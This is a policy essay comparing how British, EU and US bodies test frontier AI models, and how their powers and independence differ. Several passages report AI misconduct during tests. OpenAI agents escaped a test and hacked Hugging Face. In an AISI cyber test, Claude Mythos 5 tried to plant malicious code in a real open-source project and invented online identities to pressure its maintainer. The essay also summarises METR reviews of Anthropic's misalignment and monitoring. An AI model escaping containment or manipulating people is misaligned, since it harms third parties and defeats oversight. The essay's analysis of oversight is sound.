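Filing a report therefore works like insurance. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude knows that the controller's radar may have recorded it, and sending a form to NASA removes the penalty. If the FAA never punished anyone, pilots would lose this reason to report, so the scheme depends both on having an enforcer and on keeping the reports from it.

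NASA has received more than two million voluntary aviation safety reports since 1976, and in recent years about 100,000 annually. The reports are good at revealing hazards but can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report. Nobody is obliged to act on them, either. After the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, investigators searched pilots' voluntary reports and the FAA's own records and found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which airliners and helicopters came close to each other around the airport.

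Anonymity would be harder to arrange in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could easily identify the company from a detailed account of how its model misbehaved. A scheme could still protect the individual engineer who files the report. That may be enough, because the engineer often learns of a fault before the company's lawyers do.

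It would also need to distinguish near misses from real harm, as aviation does. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the government what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of compulsory incident reporting as another of its ten gaps. An incident with outside victims, like the Hugging Face attack, belongs with aviation's accidents, which operators must report. A model that tried to escape and failed is closer to the altitude error, and a confidential scheme would probably receive more reports of those than a compulsory one.

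Onwurah's letter also raised a more ordinary reason for firms to withhold information. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public research funder, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. ARIA doesn't test models, but a developer deciding how much to show any public body will want to know where that body's senior people might work next.

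### What developers let AISI see

AISI tests leading models before and after release. Its staff look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for ways around the safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting them. Companies use the results to strengthen those safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This is the technical help in the disclosure example, and a developer gets it without the penalty because AISI can't fine anyone. On the numbers in that example, a company should come forward even if it doesn't fear discovery. The main remaining drawbacks are bad publicity and the risk of a leak.

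When the government founded AISI in 2023, it said that AISI would not be a regulator and would not decide what the regulations should be. AISI's tests were not meant to certify any system as safe, since responsibility for safety stayed with the developer. AISI therefore does not have to make the political judgement about how much risk is acceptable. However, a company can take part in a test, receive a worrying result and release the model anyway.

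The arrangement started slowly. In 2024 the Commons science committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. In its reply the government promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and a statutory footing for AISI that would strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Access improved from late 2024, when AISI began publishing the results of tests on unreleased models. By November 2026 Britain still had no law on the safety of frontier AI.

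To test a model well, testers need the developer's help as well as access to the model. They need to know which settings bring out its full ability, what tools it works best with, and what the developer has already tried. Suppose Alder's model breaks into 45 per cent of test networks when Alder's engineers help to set it up, but only 25 per cent when the testers have just a login and the manual. A firm that resents a compulsory test can obey the law by providing only the login and manual. Much of AISI's value comes from the kind of help Alder's engineers give in this example, which is the best argument for leaving it without legal powers.

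Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so AISI needs nobody's permission to test one after release. By then, however, no one can recall it. A power to demand access before release would matter most for these models, but many of the best come from Chinese companies, against which a British law would be hard to enforce.

### The models withheld in September 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed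 the report to Bloomberg the next day.

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it while it worked with the government to widen access. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to AISI.

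The administration changed its mind quickly. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). AISI's testers were shut out for longer than those 17 days, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

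At the rate AISI has measured, the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish grows by only about 8 per cent in seventeen days. But testing after a release can't replace testing before it, because early testing is meant to let the developer fix a fault before the public has the model. By 11 October, the September models had been on sale for almost three weeks.

The episode weakens the claim that AISI keeps its access by having no powers. Both companies had been on good terms with AISI and might have preferred to keep sharing their models. They withheld them because their home government asked them to and no British law required them to share, not because they feared a British fine.

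It is less clear that a legal power would have prevailed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes that most of the firms building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, and the prospect of losing British customers would have given OpenAI and Anthropic an argument to take to the White House. That might have been enough for Opus 5.5, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering it to British customers. Companies might also have obeyed Washington and released their models in Britain late or not at all.

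### What METR saw at Anthropic

Private assessors also depend on developers' consent, and the terms can differ between assessments. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, published two rounds of work on Anthropic in autumn 2026.

The October review covered the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions.

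The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic did not block these criticisms, so a reviewer who depends on a company's permission can still be blunt.

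The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of their review have to take that judgment on trust because they can't examine the examples.

In November METR had far more information, including a private copy of the risk report and extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagrees with Anthropic over whether they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which METR considers plausible.

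Much less of the evidence was made public this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted material was confidential and could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, because a description of how a leading laboratory has accelerated its research could help others do the same. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

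A public body with a right of access would face part of the same problem, since regulators usually have a legal duty to protect trade secrets. But Anthropic couldn't veto its report. A veto can distort the public record even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, five of them critical, and firms block four of the critical ones. The public then sees six reports, only one of them critical. Outsiders also can't tell how many companies never invited a reviewer.

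When METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold, only Anthropic could decide what followed. The same is true of AISI's findings.

### When the tester causes the incident

In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

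In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes AISI's account of how the model invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. On 23 October it published an investigation into why the model had behaved as it did, as did Anthropic. Both organisations were open about the incident, but each was investigating something it had helped to cause, and each would look better if the fault lay with the other, whether in AISI's test or Anthropic's model. To its credit, AISI accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the model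 behaves.

MPs can question AISI, and did so in October, but a select committee has few people who can read a model's logs. An investigator modelled on aviation's, America's National Transportation Safety Board, would suit the case better. It would have the right to demand evidence from both AISI and the developer, but no power to punish either. It could also investigate incidents inside companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which would give its staff enough work to stay in practice.

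The need would be more pressing if AISI became a regulator. A frontier regulator's first rules would include some on how to contain dangerous models during tests, and AISI would be enforcing them against companies while running risky tests of its own. If Alder were fined for letting a model it was testing interfere with a third party's software, it would reasonably ask what penalty AISI had faced for similar failures.

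### Who would hold the powers in Britain

The British proposals agree that voluntary access isn't enough. They differ over who should get the new powers, and partly over which dangers those powers should address.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single regulator to monitor risks, receive complaints, impose transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. Some uses of AI would be illegal, and other high-risk systems would need approval in advance. The committee is most concerned about harms that come from the way people use AI. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives examples such as profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately harm ethnic minorities, and flagging workers for discipline without good cause. The evidence of these harms is in the records of prisons and employers, so AISI's laboratory tests would never find it. Few of those organisations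 would volunteer it, so the case for combining monitoring with legal powers is stronger here than for frontier models.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focuses on frontier models. The ten gaps it identifies include the lack of legal powers to access models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to restrict or halt a release. It says that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ". In its summary, the committee says AISI is not a regulator but doesn't name the body that should hold the missing powers. One reading is that a new regulator would hold them all. Parliament could instead give AISI the right to demand access to a model, and give another body the power to fine a company that refused or to stop a release.

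ControlAI would give both assessment and enforcement to AISI, as an independent regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says that the government has already promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. The promise was weaker than this suggests, because the government also spoke of voluntary collaboration, which implied that AISI would still depend on companies' goodwill even with a legal basis. A reorganisation has since abolished the department, and the AI minister now works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. An AISI with enforcement powers would need protection from a parent department that also wants the industry to grow.

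One advantage of ControlAI's plan is that AISI already has the testers, and a new regulator would have to compete with it for the same few specialists. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can't be a substitute for regulation as it stands, since it can neither make a company engage with it nor respond if it finds a serious risk. That supports giving some body the powers, but it doesn't settle whether the Tony Blair Institute is right that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body if it received them. The withheld models suggest that this standing protects AISI's access less than the institute supposed, though it may still explain why engineers help with the tests.

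Dividing the powers would keep some of that help. If AISI could demand a model but not penalise the company for what it found, the company would have no legal choice about the test and less reason to obstruct it. It would still have some reason, because it would know that a bad result could reach the regulator. Parliament could bar the regulator from using voluntary reports of near misses against the firms that made them, as the FAA's rules do for pilots, but it could hardly order the regulator to ignore a test showing that a model on sale was dangerous.

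The government hasn't chosen. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI", and indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

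Burnham was responding partly to a letter from AISI that had arrived the day before. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read out its warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. He promised to publish the letter that afternoon. AISI, an adviser with no powers, had got its warning to the head of government and into the public record in about a day. But it had written about the industry in general and asked nothing of any particular company.

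## AI testing inside an enforcing or political authority

AISI can warn the prime minister but can't make a company answer its questions. The European Union has given its testers that kind of power. The EU's AI Office evaluates general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks, and enforces the rules for them under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also runs trade policy and tries to make European industry more competitive. The US government's testers have fewer legal powers over developers and work closer to the president.

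### From an alert to a fine

The AI Office can act on its own suspicions or on a warning from outside scientists. These scientists sit on a panel of 60 experts "intended to support the enforcement activities" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. It may also send one if it suspects that a model belongs in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties because the models could cause large-scale harm.

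| Step | Who decides | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | The Commission needs the information to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | The information isn't enough to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
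| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Commission | The measures are necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | The developer broke the rules, or refused information or access, intentionally or through negligence |

If the panel suspects that Alder's model can break into company networks, it can issue an alert only if at least 31 of its 60 members vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start when it receives them.

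If the Office takes up the case, it can ask for Alder's own test results or go straight to testing the model. Article 92 lets the European Commission request the source code and access to the model through the interface that programmers use or by other technical means. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to run the tests. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with Alder about its internal tests and safeguards.

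If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the European Commission can tell Alder to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also allows it to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If Alder offers commitments of its own instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

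The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder's turnover is €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million. The same cap covers a refusal to hand over documents or give access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If the cap for refusing a test were only €100 million, Alder might refuse any test that it expected to lead to a larger fine.

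### How independent the scientific panel is

The panel is the closest thing in this system to a separate assessor, and its rules protect it well from industry influence. During their two-year terms, members can't be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish their interests, and most of them work in universities.

The rules protect the panel much less against the enforcer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses the members and appoints the chair, although the panel recommends a candidate. The AI Office and the Commission's research service run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. A member who wants information from a developer needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether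 the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it.

The Office must give the panel reasons for refusing such a request, but the regulation doesn't require any when the Office closes an alert without acting on it. It is also unclear whether the public would learn of an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the rule doesn't mention alerts. The EU's food safety authority, by contrast, has to publish its opinions.

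Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, members would spend more time on the paid work. But a scientist who correctly warned Europe about a dangerous AI model would gain a good deal of reputation, which may matter more to them than the fee.

One panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. He has only one of the panel's 60 votes, so this overlap matters less than the Office's control over what the panel can see.

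Close ties have a practical advantage. If the Office acts on an alert, the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on what to do, so people who understand the evidence are present when officials choose the remedy. A panel without close ties would need another way to correct an official who misread its alert.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers had to comply with the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after enforcement began, using its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

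In July, just before the powers took effect, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which made this approach look rather passive. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Office's right to demand information is of limited use if its officials don't know what to ask about. Its confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models may help them find out.

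The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative" and the requests as more demanding than their official title, "Simple request for information", suggested (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but don't open one themselves.

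In May, Christoph had said the Office could begin either by sending routine requests to all the companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice or by waiting for a particular company to fail. Writing to more than 30 companies at once is much closer to the routine approach. It also avoids a problem inspectors in other fields have faced, because a company that receives the same questions as its competitors has less reason to feel accused.

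The scientific panel had held its first meeting by the start of August. On 9 October it held a special meeting on cases in which people had lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and the prospect of AI that improves itself. The European Commission announced the meeting on the panel's web page but, as of 5 November, had announced no qualified alert there. The panel may have sent one in confidence, or its members may have found it easier to talk to the Office directly.

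By early December, the Commission had apparently imposed no fines and ordered no model withdrawn under its new powers. Four months is too short to conclude that the Office is lenient. When the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to large online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened cases against several within months but imposed no fines in the first year, according to Christoph. An open letter that the campaign group SaferAI helped organise urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

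EU legislators had also amended the Act before enforcement began, through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people who haven't consented. The package did not reduce the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

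However, the amendments also gave the Office more to supervise. It now enforces parts of the Act for AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, as the European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office that must work out whether a model could escape human control now also handles cases such as a chatbot that doesn't tell users they are talking to a machine. Chatbot cases like this are far easier to finish and count, so the Office may come to favour them unless managers protect the testers' time.

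### Too few testers, and a Commission with other aims

Stan (2026) reported that the unit using the new powers had 36 people (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Agence Europe had reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission was also hiring 38 people to monitor AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Even if all 38 joined the unit, it would have only 74 staff. Christoph notes that the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

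The shortage affects assessment more than paperwork. The unit had 36 people to question more than 30 companies, or roughly one person per company, and that person might have to read the answers, check them and design a test. Outside evaluators could do some of the testing, but Christoph points out that very few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. If the Office can't run its own tests, it will have to rely on what developers report about theirs, whatever its legal powers.

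The Commission's economic aims create a separate problem. Abate's job at the AI Office covers support for "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing and evaluation. The Office has also invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of hubs that help businesses adopt digital technology. This promotional role is small compared with the IAEA's, but the same office houses the inspectors.

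This could bias them towards leniency or harshness. The Commission might be lenient with a European developer such as France's Mistral, whose growth it wants. It might also be harsher with American developers, which compete with European ones. Researchers could look for either bias by comparing how the Office treats Mistral with how it treats foreign developers whose models have similar abilities. There isn't yet enough of a record to do this, and a remit that mentions innovation isn't evidence that anyone has softened a test.

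Pressure from Washington could have more effect. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Tech Policy Press reported. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, so wrongly accusing OpenAI could hurt it much more than it would hurt a laboratory. If fear of a trade dispute led the advisory body in the earlier example to give a false alarm three times as much weight, its reporting threshold would rise from 10 to 25 per cent.

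An independent European agency wouldn't have to defend the EU's exports, which is a good argument for moving the testers out of the Commission. But a small agency might find it harder than the Commission to make an American company hand over a model. A compromise would be to move only the testing and leave the Commission to decide on recalls and fines.

### A classified test with one judge

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main arrangement for testing frontier models comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026. The order created a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. A model that exceeds a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

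The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can check the result. Suppose the secret threshold is a 50 per cent success rate at breaking into test networks, and Alder's model scores 45 per cent. The director could lower the threshold to 40 per cent to catch the model, and Alder would not know. An honest director could also misjudge a model, for instance if the test networks shared an unusual weakness.

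Secrecy has some justification here. Publishing a detailed hacking test could help criminals, and developers might train their models to do well or badly on a test they had seen. Few organisations know as much about hacking as the NSA. The order is also voluntary, so an error in applying the threshold might delay a developer by only a few weeks.

American officials have already taken strong action over AI models. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the response excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A public standard would have made it easier for outsiders to judge who was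 right. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors between the developers and the officials who decide. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money because their agreements with the government restrict other work. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for federal use. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable.

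It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Currently, a company that doesn't get early access can't find out why, and a competitor might get access through political connections.

The research centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the AI industry, because their sponsor is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Federation treats their existing relationships with the agencies that run the classified tests as an advantage, and those relationships probably would make the work faster. But a laboratory that hopes to renew its contract has a reason not to embarrass its sponsor. It would be more likely to catch a faulty test than to report that the director had moved the threshold for political reasons. Congress could protect against that by requiring the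 assessors to send their findings to its intelligence committees as well, since their members can read classified reports.

### The testing centre and the White House

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates the abilities and safety of advanced models. It can't fine anyone, but its closeness to politicians is a problem.

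In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

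The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Its sources were two former government officials who asked not to be named. The White House didn't answer its specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

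Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could change or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It could use both, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and it has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is filling in.

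No one has shown that the White House altered any of the centre's findings. The stronger evidence of a problem is that the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By August members of Congress were asking why. The plan to move the three officials became public only in October, so it can't be the whole explanation, but Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross came in the spring. The lack of a stable director and the loss of staff could also explain why the reports stopped. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because they have no new reports to compare with the old ones.

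CAISSI's separation from enforcement did not prevent any of this. The Associated Press compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results for buyers to look up, and sets safety standards. That agency publishes its results even though it can also order manufacturers to recall cars. CAISSI has stopped telling the public what it finds, although it has no power to punish.

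The new managers also have other interests in the results. In September, Cairncross's office asked developers to hold back new models from AISI. If CAISSI's tests showed that a model was dangerous, Cairncross would have to consider how that affected relations with Britain, American companies and the government's own use of the model. A minister or president should weigh such things when deciding what to do, but the person who measures how often a model breaks into a network should not have to.

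### Letting the industry pay

Putting the testers outside the government would make them harder for the White House to control. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes violations. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

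Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the industry would pay for staff and computing power. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process was shown to work, models would have to go through it before being released in the United States. The body would then both assess models and, in effect, control their release.

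The administration was already considering something similar. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Its supporters hoped it would replace June's unpredictable interventions with a settled procedure. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who rarely agree, praised Hassabis's ideas. The administration then internally circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on the order had stalled.

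Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy had already warned that the details would matter more than the choice of regulatory model. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compare a developer-funded testing body with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA tries to limit this conflict by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives can acquire interests of their own.

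The comparison with rating agencies is only partly fair. A company that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. A single testing body with a compulsory levy wouldn't have to compete for customers. Having few payers is a bigger worry. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it could lose one without much harm to its budget. If five developers each paid a fifth of an AI body's budget and taking part was still voluntary, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share.

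Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise other difficulties that FINRA has never faced. A list of what each unreleased model can do would be valuable to foreign spies, and some of it would have to be secret. Allied governments might not accept an American body funded by American companies. The public might not trust a body that tested for hacking risks but ignored risks to jobs and privacy. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and the models can change after a test. Unless the law guarantees access, the body will see only what developers choose to show it.

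They propose separating three functions from the start, with different structures and funding. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies should not fund the writing of them. Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for running tests, which companies could fund through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. The third function, evaluation, is the testing itself.

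This would let Alder's money help build a set of simulated company networks but not influence how many break-ins count as too many. That division seems right, since rivals can spot faults in shared equipment more easily than a limit that somebody has quietly set too high. However, a company that pays for the test networks can still influence which kinds of network they include, and a model may look safer on some than on others.

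Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both writes the specification and judges the result, two of the functions they would separate. But the functions they separate are mostly within assessment and standard-setting. Congress would still have to decide who could stop Alder from releasing a model that failed.

### Independence from enforcers, politicians and industry

All these plans promise independence, but from different people. An assessor can be independent of the enforcer and still answer to a president, as CAISSI does, or be independent of the industry and still rely on the enforcer for information, as the European panel does.

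| Assessor | From the enforcer | From political leaders | From industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No; it enforces the Act itself | No; it is part of the Commission | Largely; it has public money and a legal right of access |
| EU scientific panel | Partly; it needs the AI Office to obtain information | Partly; the Commission appoints it | Yes; AI providers' staff can't be members |
| NSA, under the order | No; its director also designates models | No; the president chooses its director | Partly; it has public money, but developers take part voluntarily |
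| CAISSI | Partly; it can't punish, but its department runs export controls | No; its officials have been asked to report to the White House | Partly; it has public money but relies on cooperation for access |
| FINRA-style body | Probably not; it could control access to the market | Partly; the SEC would supervise it | No; developers would pay for it |

Each kind of dependence has different signs. Developers who fear an enforcer are likely to be less forthcoming, giving shorter answers and bringing more lawyers to meetings. Political control is more likely to show up as dismissals, budget cuts and reports that are late or never published. If the industry has too much influence, the body is likely to be gentler with the companies that pay it most or hire most of its former staff. A regulator with its own laboratory might show no signs of political control or industry influence and still make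 developers less forthcoming.

A testing body may have to give up one kind of independence to gain another. To be free of a president's control, it needs money from outside the annual federal budget, and AI companies are the obvious source. It also needs a legal power to demand access if it is not to depend on those companies' goodwill, and somebody has to punish companies that refuse. The AI Office has that power because it is part of the Commission, which is also why a threat to European trade could affect its judgement about an American model.

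## International designs for AI and how fast each could act

An assessor that belonged to many governments would be harder for any one of them to control than the EU's AI Office or CAISSI. But those governments would first have to agree to create it, and some would want a say in what it published. Several international bodies already assess AI or something comparable, and the dates of their reports roughly indicate how long such agreement takes.

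### Where the time goes

The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce each set of reports (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*). Its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, takes about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. AI changes too quickly for either schedule. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in five years. The trend may not last that long, but even if progress were much slower, a report that took five years would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

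The International AI Safety Report comes out about once a year. Britain commissioned it in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, with support from 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the writing. The team published an interim version six months after the summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, with two short updates between the full report and the second edition.

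The report took less time partly because it covered only the risks of advanced general-purpose AI, and partly because Bengio had full editorial control. Government representatives could comment on the interim version and record a dissent, but they couldn't block any of the text. The report was published despite an objection from Ireland's representative that its tone was "excessively negative". At the IPCC, governments could have spent a night negotiating over such an objection.

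Pouget and colleagues also list the drawbacks of this speed. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain alone set the procedures. The writers used research that no journal had reviewed, because much of the best work on AI appears that way first. They had no way to use companies' confidential data.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and can publish short briefs between its yearly reports. The General Assembly set it up on 26 August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. They first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. On 21 September they released their first brief, about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. Two months is quick for an international body, but the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about a third in that time, at the rate AISI has measured.

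| Assessor | Time between main reports | Who settles the wording |
|---|---|---|
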